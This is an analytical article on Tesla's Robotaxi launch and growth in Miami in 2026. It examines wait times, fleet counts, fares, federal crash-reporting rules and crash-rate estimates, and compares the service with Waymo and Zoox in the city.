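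Both methods record the wait that Tesla quotes, which can be a small part of the delay. A Reuters reporter in Dallas tried for 36 minutes before the app offered a car, which was 19 minutes away. When he first asked for a ride, Uber had a car eight minutes away. The Tesla avoided the main expressway, took nearly 35 minutes to drive about five miles, and stopped a 15-minute walk from his destination, Dallas City Hall. In Houston, another Reuters reporter got one ride. Tesla canceled her second, and she found no other car in the next half hour.

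Dallas and Houston are the closest precedents for Miami's first weeks, because Tesla also opened in those cities with a few cars in a small area. By December, the Miami service had been running for five months and Tesla had a far larger fleet, so these tests are a poor guide to the service now.

### How the fleet grew

Texas published its first count on May 28, when its new authorization rules took effect. The register listed 42 Tesla cars and 577 Waymo cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Bloomberg described the 42 as operating, but EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) pointed out that the register counts cars a company has entered, and that only about 20 had given driverless rides in the previous week. Tesla's total reached 59 by June 9, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi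 Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

The register then grew quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Teslas authorized in Texas | Teslas that outsiders counted in service |
|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 42 | 20 unsupervised, all in Texas |
| Mid-July | about 175 | about 21 unsupervised, all cities |
| Early September | about 420 | – |
| October 21 | 811 | – |
| November 10 | 1,302 | – |
| December 4 | 1,958 | more than 1,300, all cities |

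The July figure for authorized cars comes from *Tesla's Robotaxi Expansion Continues with New Markets and Fleet Growth*, a summary by the financial-data service SentiSense, and is less certain than the others. If it is about right, Tesla quadrupled its authorized fleet between late May and mid-July while the number of unsupervised cars in service hardly changed, so the size of the authorized fleet was a poor measure of service.

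By December the two numbers had moved closer together. Kothari took the figure of more than 1,300 cars from Robotaxi Tracker. The site's *Live Fleet Data and Wait Times* says that volunteers photograph cars and record their license plates, and that administrators check the format of the plates and look for duplicates. The site will miss cars in places with few volunteers. It can also overcount, because a car photographed in October may be in a repair shop in December. A gold Cybercab is much easier to notice than a Model Y, so the count may be more complete for Cybercabs.

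Even so, the growth is real, since an error in the tracker might be a few hundred cars but could hardly explain a rise from 20 to 1,300. Insurance Journal cited Musk's prediction that Tesla would have "500 or more" cars in the Austin area by the end of 2025. Tesla passed 500 authorized cars in all of Texas about nine months after that deadline, then added more than a thousand in about two months.

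On November 10 Tesla also overtook Waymo on the Texas register, by 1,302 cars to 1,297, and a week later it added 200 Cybercabs in one day. Tesla can add cars to the register long before it needs them, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company gave more rides.

Little of this growth can be traced to Miami. Of the 1,958 cars on the Texas register on December 4, 1,224 were Cybercabs, which Miami customers couldn't yet ride in, and a car on that register doesn't necessarily operate in Florida. Kothari's total isn't broken down by city. Tesla has since added downtown and overnight service in Miami, so it very likely has more than three cars there now, but there is no reliable public figure.

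More cars did not immediately end the waits in Austin either, where Cybercab riders were still complaining about them in September.

### How far away the nearest car is

A simple calculation shows how the waiting time depends on the number of free cars and the size of the service area. Suppose that *n* free cars are scattered at random over an area *A*, and ignore the edges. The chance that no car is within a distance *r* of the customer is about *e*^(−π*r*²*n*/*A*). Adding up this chance over all distances gives the average distance to the nearest car:

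average distance ≈ 0.5 × √(*A*/*n*)

With five cars available in the original Miami area of about 12 square miles, the nearest is on average 0.8 miles from a customer. With five in the present area, which is 59 square miles by the larger estimate, the nearest is 1.7 miles away. The car might drive 1.3 times these distances because streets rarely run straight to the customer. At an average of 15 mph, the wait rises from about four minutes to nine.

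The table gives the average wait in minutes for other numbers of free cars. All of these numbers are assumptions, since Tesla hasn't published the real ones.

| Free cars | 12 square miles | 31 square miles | 59 square miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To keep the wait at four minutes as the area grew, Tesla would have needed five times as many free cars, or about 25. Short waits are expensive because the wait is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of free cars. Halving it takes four times as many free cars, and some of them will then stand idle for much of the day.

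Real waits could be shorter than these if Tesla spaces out its free cars. If the cars formed a perfect square grid, the 0.5 in the formula would fall to about 0.38. Waits could also be longer, because customers near the boundary have cars on only one side and a car that avoids expressways may have to take a longer route. The formula also doesn't account for times when every car is busy, which was probably the bigger problem in Austin.

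A Miami customer could use the formula in reverse to estimate the number of available cars. If the app regularly quotes a wait of about 15 minutes in the middle of the service area, and traffic moves at about 15 mph, Tesla probably has only about two available cars in the 59 square miles. A single quote would be weak evidence, since the nearest car might happen to be far away at that moment.

### What a ride costs

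Tesla's fares in Miami follow its introductory program in Texas, a "simple flat rate" plus taxes and fees, according to Alvarez. The flat rate is probably a fixed formula rather than a single price for every ride, such as the $4.20 that Tesla first charged in Austin. In an older version of *Get Started With Robotaxi*, Tesla promised a "simple, affordable rate" for all rides in the area, and its later fares in Texas depended on distance.

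The Driven (2026) reported in March that Tesla had changed its fare formula from $3.25 plus $1.00 a mile to $3.00 plus $1.40 a mile. Before taxes and fees, a five-mile ride would cost $8.25 under the old formula and $10.00 under the new one. In April, however, FOX 4 gave the old formula for Dallas, citing Tesla's website. Tesla may have offered new cities a lower price, or its website may have been out of date. Miami's fares may be similar, but neither formula is confirmed there.

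There is also no published like-for-like comparison with Waymo in Miami. It would require checking the same trip at the same hour in both apps, but few trips were possible in both at launch because Tesla's service area was mostly west of Waymo's. Tesla's expansion into downtown and Brickell in November made the comparison much easier.

Evidence from other places suggests that Tesla is cheaper. Alvarez wrote that Tesla's early rides in Dallas and Houston cost roughly half as much as comparable Waymo rides. In a 2026 study of Bay Area prices, Waymo rides averaged $19.69, Uber rides $17.47 and Lyft rides $15.47, according to the price-guide site ThePricer. Tesla was substantially cheaper than all three, but its customers waited longer. Tesla still pays a driver in every Bay Area car, so its low fares there are probably meant to win customers and don't show that driverless rides are cheap to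 provide.

The value of the lower fare depends on the wait. A customer who saves $8 by waiting an extra 20 minutes is saving $24 per hour of waiting. Many people would accept that on a free afternoon, but few would on the way to the airport.

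## What the crash data can show about safety

Tesla has run cars without an employee aboard for less than a year. These cars have driven enough miles for outsiders to estimate how often they crash, but far too few to estimate how often they kill someone. Hardly any of the published evidence comes from Miami.

### What counts as a crash

People who argue about whether Robotaxis are safer than human drivers often compare different kinds of events. Brushing a trash can is a form of contact, but a human driver probably wouldn't call the police about it. Crashes that police record are more serious on average, and only some of them injure anyone.

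| Measure | Miles per event, US drivers | Problem with using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Unknown | People rarely report scrapes |
| Crashes, including unreported ones | About 200,000 | Nobody knows how many go unreported |
| Police-reported crashes | About 500,000 | States have different reporting thresholds |
| Injury crashes | Depends heavily on the type of road | Some injuries come to light only later |
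| Deaths | About 83 million | Too rare to measure in a small fleet |

The two crash figures come from TechSpot, a technology news site, which took the police-reported rate from NHTSA. Tesla has used similar benchmarks for its driver-assistance software. Its figures for American drivers were about 505,000 miles per major collision and 178,000 per minor one, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. The figure for deaths follows from the 2024 US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

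Comparing every scrape by a robotaxi with only the crashes that human drivers report to the police is an easy mistake, and it would make almost any robotaxi look dangerous.

### What Tesla has to report

Most of the public evidence comes from reports required by a federal order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Tesla must file a report if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact. It must also report a collision between other vehicles if its own car allegedly contributed.

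Tesla has five days to report a crash after learning that someone died or went to the hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. It has until the 15th of the following month to report less serious crashes, including any with more than $1,000 of property damage. Below $1,000, Tesla must still report the crash if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The records may therefore omit a crash in which another driver does $600 of damage to a Robotaxi's bumper.

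The reporting rules are looser for Level 2 software, which a human supervises. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report those crashes only if they involve a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist. This probably applies to Tesla's Bay Area service, where a driver supervises every car. If so, a minor collision in San Francisco would not appear in the records, even though the miles driven there count toward Tesla's total paid miles.

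A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. Tesla redacted its Robotaxi narratives until May 2026. The records on Tesla's driver-assistance software are a separate data set. Hill and Parkinson (2026) complained in November that redactions still limit what the public can learn from those records, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

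Tesla writes the reports itself, and NHTSA publishes them largely as submitted. The company has a strong reason to report truthfully and on time, since the penalty for failing to do so can reach $27,874 per violation per day. A bigger limitation is that companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far they drive. They also file nothing for a month without a crash, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, so a month with no reports could mean either that there were no crashes or that no cars were running.

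### Finding Miami in the records

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets. Readers can look for Miami crashes by filtering the file for automated driving systems to rows where the reporting company is Tesla and the state is Florida. Searching for "Miami" alone would miss crashes in Doral and the other cities inside the service area. The file for Level 2 systems mostly covers private owners' cars, so it doesn't belong in the count.

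One crash can have several reports, so the next step is to keep the latest version of each report and merge those with the same NHTSA incident number. The narrative is worth reading because the other columns don't always make clear who was driving. The public files give only the month of a crash, and they lag behind events. A report on a late-November crash isn't due until mid-December unless the crash was serious, so the records can't yet show how the cars have performed in downtown Miami, which Tesla added in November.

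There is no published count of Tesla's crashes in Miami. The best-documented crashes were in Texas, and the problems early riders described in Miami were mostly delays. Crashes may still have occurred in Miami, because a minor collision could easily be in the federal files without any newspaper reporting it.

A July 2026 crash in Miami Beach shows why each entry needs to be read. A Waymo slowed to a stop as another car pulled into the road. The other car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, throwing the bicycle into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to the hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces Waymo's account, lists this as a Waymo crash with a cyclist. That is correct under the order, but anyone who only counted entries would wrongly blame the Waymo.

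### How many miles the cars have driven

Tesla has announced several mileage totals, and they count different things.

| Date in 2026 | Miles | What Tesla counted |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | 2.4 million | Paid miles, with or without an employee in the car |
| July 22 | 380,000 | Unsupervised miles |
| September 3 | 1 million | Unsupervised miles |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | Miles in its Robotaxi safety report |
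| About October 21 | 3.3 million | Unsupervised miles |
| December 2 | 10 million | "Autonomous" miles |

Juurikas took the total of 2.4 million miles from Tesla's shareholder report. It is much larger than the 380,000 miles announced three weeks later because it includes the Bay Area and a year of Austin rides with monitors. It also ends before the Miami service opened, so it provides no evidence about Miami.

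The unsupervised total then rose quickly. Tesla announced at its Cybercab event in Austin that it had reached one million miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, describes these as miles without a monitor in the car. Unsupervised mileage is the best figure to use for Miami, where Tesla has run without monitors from the start.

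The 10 million figure is harder to interpret because it may include supervised rides and, as Kothari noted, testing before a launch. The implied daily mileage per car doesn't settle the question, because it is plausible for a taxi that runs around the clock either way. If every mile was unsupervised, the fleet added about 6.7 million in six weeks, or 160,000 a day. With around 1,000 cars in service on average, each would have driven 160 miles a day. If the total includes at least two million supervised miles from before July, each car drove about 110 miles a day. The safest estimate is that Tesla's cars had driven between 3.3 million and 10 million miles without an employee aboard by early December, and probably well over half of the larger figure.

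### The estimate of one crash per 55,000 miles

The most widely repeated crash rate, roughly one crash per 55,000 miles, comes from Electrek's January 2026 article *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*. It is based on nine crashes that Tesla reported in Austin between July and November 2025 and a total of about 500,000 miles, which Electrek read off a chart in Tesla's earnings report.

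Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, and the Robotaxis crashed nine times as often as that. When unreported crashes are included, human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, and the Robotaxis crashed 3.6 times as often.

A month later, Fortune (2026) reported similar results from more data, with 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives the same number of crashes, also from Tesla's filings. Fortune compared this rate with a benchmark from Tesla's safety reports, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and the Robotaxis' rate was about four times as high. Electrek was probably repeating this calculation in its July story on the Miami map, which said Tesla's crash rate was roughly four times that of the average driver. The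 figure therefore describes cars in Austin with monitors aboard, months before any Robotaxi carried a customer in Miami.

The ninefold ratio is misleading because many of the Austin crashes would not have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. One of the original nine crashes was a collision with an animal, and another happened while the car was backing up at 6 mph. Futurism's *Room For Improvement* lists later crashes, including one with a bus while the Robotaxi was stationary and one with a truck at 4 mph. If the police would have recorded only three of the original nine, the rate would be one per 167,000 miles, three times the human rate.

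The ratio of 3.6 is a closer comparison, but it still has problems. National averages include a lot of highway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile than driving on the city streets that Robotaxis use. The crashes reported under the order also include ones that other drivers caused. If the chart showed only paid miles, as Tesla's later charts do, the calculation included crashes that happened while the cars were empty but left out the miles they drove empty.

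In one of the nine crashes, a car hit a fixed object at 8 mph in July 2025, causing a minor injury. This appears to be the crash in which a remote employee drove a car into a metal fence, so it may be little evidence of how the software drives.

The monitors bias the estimate in the other direction. Electrek argued in March that the monitors had presumably prevented other crashes, so the software alone would have done worse than the records suggest. This is a strong objection to using the Austin data to defend Tesla, because the monitors' job was to stop the car before it hit something. Nobody outside the company knows how often they did so.

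Chance also affects the crash count. A fleet that has nine crashes could easily have a true average of anywhere from four to 17 over the same distance, or between one per 120,000 miles and one per 29,000. Even the lower rate is worse than one per 200,000, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the mismatch in definitions could explain a good part of it. The software of 2025 was probably worse than an average driver on the same streets, though it is unclear by how much. The main evidence is that the cars crashed this often even with someone aboard to stop them.

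### Cars without monitors

The newest estimate comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, November 24, 2026), which counted 43 Robotaxi crashes since July 2025 in the federal records. Of these, 24 involved cars without a monitor, like those in Miami. Cars without a monitor had driven nearly two million miles through September, so they crashed about once every 83,000 miles. Motorhead is a newsletter that is very critical of Tesla, but anyone can check its crash count against the public files.

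That is better than the rate with monitors, although Motorhead describes the trend as worsening. It reports three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, but the cars were also driving much more by then. Tesla's announcements make it possible to estimate the miles driven in each period.

| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash |
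|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 to July 31 | 9 | 480,000 | 53,000 |
| August | 9 | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| September | 6 | 1 million | 170,000 |

The mileage is approximate because Tesla's totals aren't dated at the ends of months, but at the earlier rate the cars would have had about 19 crashes in September instead of six. Late reports may add a few, but probably not 13. The September rate is close to the estimate for human drivers that includes unreported crashes. It would also help explain why Tesla expanded so fast in the fall, after Musk had told investors that safety validation was holding the service back. But this is only one month of data, and six crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 80,000 miles to one per 450,000.

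Motorhead also found five crashes since 2025 in which a remote employee was driving, two more than were publicly known in May. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the employee took over. Tesla reported its system as "verified engaged" in all five. That label may be technically correct, because the order counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the driver field and mentioned one only in the narrative. Motorhead found no comparable crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

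Whether to count these crashes depends on what is being measured. They show little about how well the software drives in traffic, but a passenger's safety depends on the whole system, including the employee who takes over when the software gets stuck.

The Cybercab, which is due to start in Miami on December 10, crashed eight times in the two months after its September launch, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that reportedly injured people happened during faster tests with a test driver. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage.

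### Tesla's own safety report

Tesla has based its safety case on more serious crashes. In July, Elluswamy told investors that the cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. He added that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Tesla cars. That can't be quite right, because in May a remote employee had driven a Robotaxi into a tree stump in Houston. Tesla also decides which incidents count as "notable", and a company that chooses its category after seeing the crashes can usually find one that excludes them all.

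The first Robotaxi safety report, published on October 22, is a better argument because it includes specific outcomes. According to DoNews' summary, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the cars had driven 3.1 million miles through October 18 with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla calculated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance.

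This summary is also AI-generated, and it seems to list the wrong cities. It attributes the miles to seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, but the California cars have drivers. The mileage is close to the 3.3 million unsupervised miles Tesla had reached a few days later, so the list probably covers the whole service rather than only the cities in the safety data.

If human drivers would have had nine injury crashes, a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had only about a one in 8,000 chance (*e*^(−9)) of having none, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The airbag figure is weaker evidence but still suggestive, with a corresponding chance of about one in 55.

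The weak point in Tesla's safety claim is its benchmark of nine expected injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, and the claim depends on it almost entirely. At one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, American drivers would have about six crashes of every kind over that distance, and most of those would injure nobody. Tesla's benchmark must therefore be several times the national average. It could still be fair, since Robotaxis drive in cities, which have more crashes per mile than highways do. But if the right number were two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 14 percent chance of having no injury crashes.

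The count of zero injuries may also be too low. In September, a Robotaxi in Dallas carrying two riders drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider later said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists the case as a minor injury with hospitalization. The order requires Tesla to report such claims before verifying them, so Tesla may have left this one out of its safety report because it had not confirmed the injury. One injury instead of none matters little if the benchmark is nine, but it matters a great deal if the benchmark is two, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would then have a 40 percent chance of doing as well.

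Tesla also advertises that drivers who use FSD go about 2.9 million miles between major collisions. That figure doesn't show how safe the Miami Robotaxis are, because those drivers are there to correct the software's mistakes.

### How far a clean record can go

A simple rule shows how much a fleet can prove by not having crashes. Suppose its cars have driven *n* miles without some kind of event, and the true rate is *r* per mile. The chance of such a clean record is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, then:

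true rate ≤ 3/*n*

The human rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars do at least as well, Tesla would need 3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million), or about 250 million miles, without a death. If all of its 10 million autonomous miles were unsupervised and nobody had died, the upper bound on its death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, 25 times the human rate. Human drivers would have an 89 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without a death.

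At 160,000 miles a day, Tesla would need about four more years to reach 250 million, or less if its fleet grows. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but Tesla keeps changing its software, so miles driven in 2026 may be poor evidence about the software in use in 2028.

Waymo had covered more than 200 million autonomous miles by August and says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). But David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote early this year that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver, according to Fortune (2026).

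Miami's record can show far less. Tesla doesn't publish its mileage there, but if three cars each drove 100 miles a day in July, they would have covered about 8,700 miles by the end of the month. Having no crashes over that distance would rule out only a very high crash rate, worse than one per 2,900 miles.

Tesla would need to drive 600,000 miles in Miami without a crash to show that its cars there crash no more than once per 200,000 miles. At the rate in Motorhead's count, the cars would have about seven crashes in that distance. A few reportable crashes in Miami would therefore be unsurprising as the fleet grows, and would not suggest that the city is especially hard for the software.

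### A good ride in the rain

Tesla launched the service in the middle of Miami's rainy season, which runs from about May to October. Rain is a fair test for cars that rely on cameras alone, because water can blur a lens and wet roads reflect light. Juurikas noted that the Model Ys Tesla was preparing for the service have a washer for the rear camera.

A video of a good ride through puddles shows that the software can drive on a wet street, which some skeptics of camera-only cars might have doubted, but not how often it fails there. Software that fails on one ride in five could still complete a dozen good rides in a row, and a passenger would want a failure rate thousands of times lower than that. People are also more likely to post videos of impressive or frightening rides than of dull ones.

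Tesla's habit of closing the service in bad weather makes the crash record harder to interpret. Closing is probably safer than driving, but it means the cars drive few miles in the conditions that would test them most. The crash rate could stay low through a Miami summer partly because the cars were parked during storms. It would help to know the number of crashes per mile in the rain and the share of rainy hours in which the service stayed open. The federal reports record road conditions for each crash, but not the miles driven in those conditions.

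### Speeding in school zones

Crash reports also don't include dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. The clearest example is speeding in active school zones, the subject of a petition that NHTSA has numbered DP26010 and is handling separately from its Cybercab audit.

The petition's three videos are too few to estimate how often the cars speed, but they could still be enough to justify an investigation. If a video of a car speeding past a school is genuine and the limit was in force, it shows that the software can make that mistake. A video of a car obeying the limit is weaker evidence, because even flawed software would be expected to manage one clean trip. Software also tends to repeat its mistakes, so if it misreads a certain kind of flashing sign, it may do so at every school with that sign, in Miami as well as in Texas.

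The videos may have innocent explanations, such as a reduced limit that ended a minute earlier or a camera angle that hides the sign. Granting the petition would only open an investigation. Federal law gives NHTSA 120 days to decide, until late January 2027, though the agency often takes longer. Tesla's cars record their speed and position, so the agency could compare those logs with school schedules to find out how common the problem is.

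## Waymo, Zoox and Tesla in Miami

When Tesla opened its service in Miami, Waymo had been carrying paying passengers there for more than five months. Zoox had announced plans to run robotaxis in the city, at first only for employees and people close to them. Refresh Miami wrote that Tesla faced "fast-moving competition".

Two services compete for a customer if they offer the same trips to the same people at the same hours, so the closest competitor to every robotaxi in Miami is an Uber or Lyft with a human driver, which will take almost anyone almost anywhere in the county at any hour. A company that serves only downtown isn't competing for a ride from Doral to Sweetwater, and a company that takes only invited riders isn't competing for anyone without an invitation.

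### Waymo's head start

Waymo tested its cars in Miami for about a year before opening its robotaxi service there on January 22, 2026. Miami was the first of around a dozen cities where it planned to launch that year, according to TTNews' *Waymo Launches Miami Robotaxi Service, Testing at Airport*. Waymo gradually invited riders from a waiting list of nearly 10,000 residents.

Waymo's first service area covered 60 square miles, including Brickell, Wynwood, the Design District and Coral Gables, according to its launch notice (Waymo, 2026). The Miami Herald's *Want to ride in a driverless vehicle?* described it as most of the city of Miami plus Coral Gables and South Miami. Waymo therefore started in the busy districts that Tesla left out in July.

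At first the cars stayed off highways, and Waymo would not say how many it was using (Dahlberg, 2026, *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami*). In April the company opened the service to everyone and announced highway rides. It later expanded the service area to about 150 square miles, according to Premier Guide Miami. Waymo's cars had probably reached Miami Beach by July, since one was involved in the crash there in which another car hit a cyclist.

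Waymo said in January that it would "soon" serve Miami International Airport, and it was already testing there. It is unclear whether customers can now use Waymo at the terminals.

Waymo's fleet in Miami is also unknown, but it must be much larger than Tesla's was in July. Waymo had about 2,500 cars nationally in November 2025 and nearly 4,000 by June 2026. Even 2 percent of the June fleet would be almost 80 cars, while Tesla had two or three in service in Miami. By September Waymo was operating in 14 cities and had just begun to admit riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Tesla had opened in Tampa in July, so both companies now carry customers there as well as in Miami.

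### Highways, construction zones and floods

Waymo offered highway rides to Miami customers for only a few weeks. On May 21 it suspended them across the United States and paused all service in Atlanta while it worked on how its software handles construction zones and flooded roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026). The highway suspension affected Miami, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. Rides on ordinary streets continued there.

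One passenger, Elliot Slade, had posted two days earlier that a Waymo "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. SFist (2026) reported that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator taking over just before this began. Waymo's remote staff are supposed to advise its cars without driving them, so the operator may have given the car bad advice, or the software may have made the mistake by itself. Waymo replied that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, which is reassuring about the average trip but doesn't explain what went wrong on this one.

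In June Waymo filed a recall with federal regulators after 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May. All 13 were in Phoenix or the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). The recall was a software update, and it covered nearly 4,000 cars because they all needed it. Miami customers also lost their highway rides because of these incidents.

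The flooding problem matters more in Miami, where summer storms often leave water on the streets. In the spring Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because a software defect made some of them drive into flooded roads, and it paused its Atlanta service after a car stopped in floodwater, according to The Independent's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (2026). Tesla's first riders in Miami were pleased with how their car handled mild flooding, but Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles and so had far more chances to mishandle a flood.

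It is unclear whether Waymo has resumed highway rides in Miami. In May it said that it expected to restore them soon. On August 4 it announced that it would soon begin driverless testing on freeways in Dallas, which it called the final step before offering freeway rides to customers there. Waymo had evidently not given up on highways, and it seems unlikely to keep the old ones closed for long while starting on new ones.

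### Zoox's slower start

Zoox builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals and can drive equally well in either direction. It seats four passengers on two facing benches. Zoox had been testing its technology in Miami since mid-2024, using ordinary cars fitted with its equipment. In March 2026 it announced that it would bring the purpose-built vehicle to the city too, according to WLRN's *Zoox to begin testing robotaxi service in Miami and Austin* (2026).

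Zoox planned to start in a small area of Miami with its employees, their families and friends, and to admit members of the public later through an early rider program, according to its statement in CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026). In July, Refresh Miami reported that Zoox still had no regular service in the city.

By August, Zoox had driven more than 3 million miles and carried nearly a million riders in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox had been open to the public for much longer in Las Vegas and San Francisco, so those two cities probably account for nearly all of the riders. It could have carried only a few hundred employees and friends in Miami and still reached that total.

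Zoox also could not charge fares in its own vehicle until this summer, because its earlier federal exemption covered only demonstrations. In its application, Zoox named Miami as a place it would eventually operate and promised to take no revenue from fares through its app.

The new exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and allows commercial rides. It covers parts of eight safety standards, including those for windshield wipers, lights, mirrors and brakes. Under an "enhanced oversight condition", NHTSA will issue authorizations to operate that can expand as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). The exemption alone therefore does not permit paid rides in every city at once, and it is unclear whether any authorization covers Miami.

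Funk and O'Neil (2026) reported that Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge fares. That is an obstacle in California, where Zoox needs permits from two agencies, according to InsideEVs. It should be a much smaller one in Miami, because Florida apparently requires no permit for driverless rides and forbids cities and counties to require their own. If Zoox is slow to charge fares in Miami, the more likely reasons are the federal condition, a shortage of vehicles or its own caution.

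Zoox had only 105 vehicles for all its cities when it received the exemption, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). NHTSA also changed its rules so that vehicles built before an exemption could qualify for commercial use, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Without that change, Zoox might have had to start its paid service with newly built vehicles.

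Zoox chose Las Vegas for its first paid rides, in August. The American Bazaar grouped Miami with Austin, Los Angeles and Atlanta, after Las Vegas and the Bay Area. There is no clear evidence that Zoox has begun a paid service in Miami since then.

### How little the services overlapped in July

On July 3, anyone could ride with either Tesla or Waymo. Until April, Waymo had required an invitation, which most Miami residents did not have.

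Waymo ran around the clock in the cities where it was open to everyone. Tesla closed for a few hours each night, and later in the summer it closed at 10 p.m. At midnight in August, a rider in Coral Gables could call a Waymo but not a Robotaxi.

The bigger difference was where the cars went. Tesla's area lay mostly west of Waymo's, and the clearest overlap was a corner of Coral Gables. The city of Miami's western neighborhoods may have added a little more. Both services could make a trip only if it started and ended in the shared area, so the overlap in trips was much smaller than the overlap on the map. For example, if the companies shared three of Tesla's 12 square miles, and trips started and ended at random within Tesla's area, both services could have made only one in 16 of those trips.

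Tesla also had too few cars to take much business from anyone. If two cars each gave three rides an hour for 20 hours a day, they would take at most about 120 rides a day from Waymo.

In July, Tesla and Waymo were competing mainly for a future market, because hardly any Miami customer could choose between them for a particular trip. Zoox was not competing with either company for the general public.

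### How the choice widened by December

Two changes in November made Tesla a real alternative to Waymo for some trips. Tesla extended its hours to the whole day around November 12 and added downtown and Brickell a few days later. Waymo had served Brickell since January.

| In Miami | Tesla | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 3, 2026 | January 22, 2026, by invitation; April for everyone | Plan for its own vehicle announced in March 2026 |
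| Area | 50–59 square miles | About 150 square miles | "Small area" planned at first |
| Hours | All day since November | All day | Not known |
| Vehicle | Model Y; Cybercab due on December 10 | Jaguar I-Pace | Its own four-seat vehicle |
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras, thermal cameras, lidar, radar, microphones |
| Who may ride | Anyone with the app | Anyone with the app | Employees, families and friends first; early riders later |

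The exact overlap is unknown because neither company publishes its boundary in an easily comparable form. Tesla's November expansion added about 28 square miles, by the larger estimate, and most of that is probably inside Waymo's area. As a rough calculation, if the overlap were exactly 28 square miles, about 23 percent of the possible trips in Tesla's area would also be possible with Waymo, compared with about 6 percent in the July example. The number of trips possible with both would have grown nearly ninetyfold, much more than the share, because Tesla's area also grew.

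These percentages weight every square mile equally. People travel to Brickell and downtown much more than to quiet residential areas, so the real overlap is probably larger than calculated.

Many Robotaxi customers can now take a Waymo instead, but Tesla still can't serve most Waymo trips. Even if Tesla's whole area were inside Waymo's 150 square miles, Tesla could serve at most 11 to 15 percent of the possible trips there. Tesla's best chance of winning customers in the shared area is price, since its fares elsewhere have been lower, but customers comparing the two apps in Brickell will also see which car is closer.

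Uber and the electric-car maker Rivian intend to start a competing robotaxi service in Miami and San Francisco in 2028, according to Refresh Miami. Uber could offer driverless cars to its many Miami customers in an app they already use, whereas Tesla had to persuade people to download a new one. But the market could change a lot before 2028, given how much Tesla's fleet grew in five months.

### Cameras or lidar

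Tesla and its rivals disagree about which sensors a self-driving car needs. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and Zoox also use lidar and radar.

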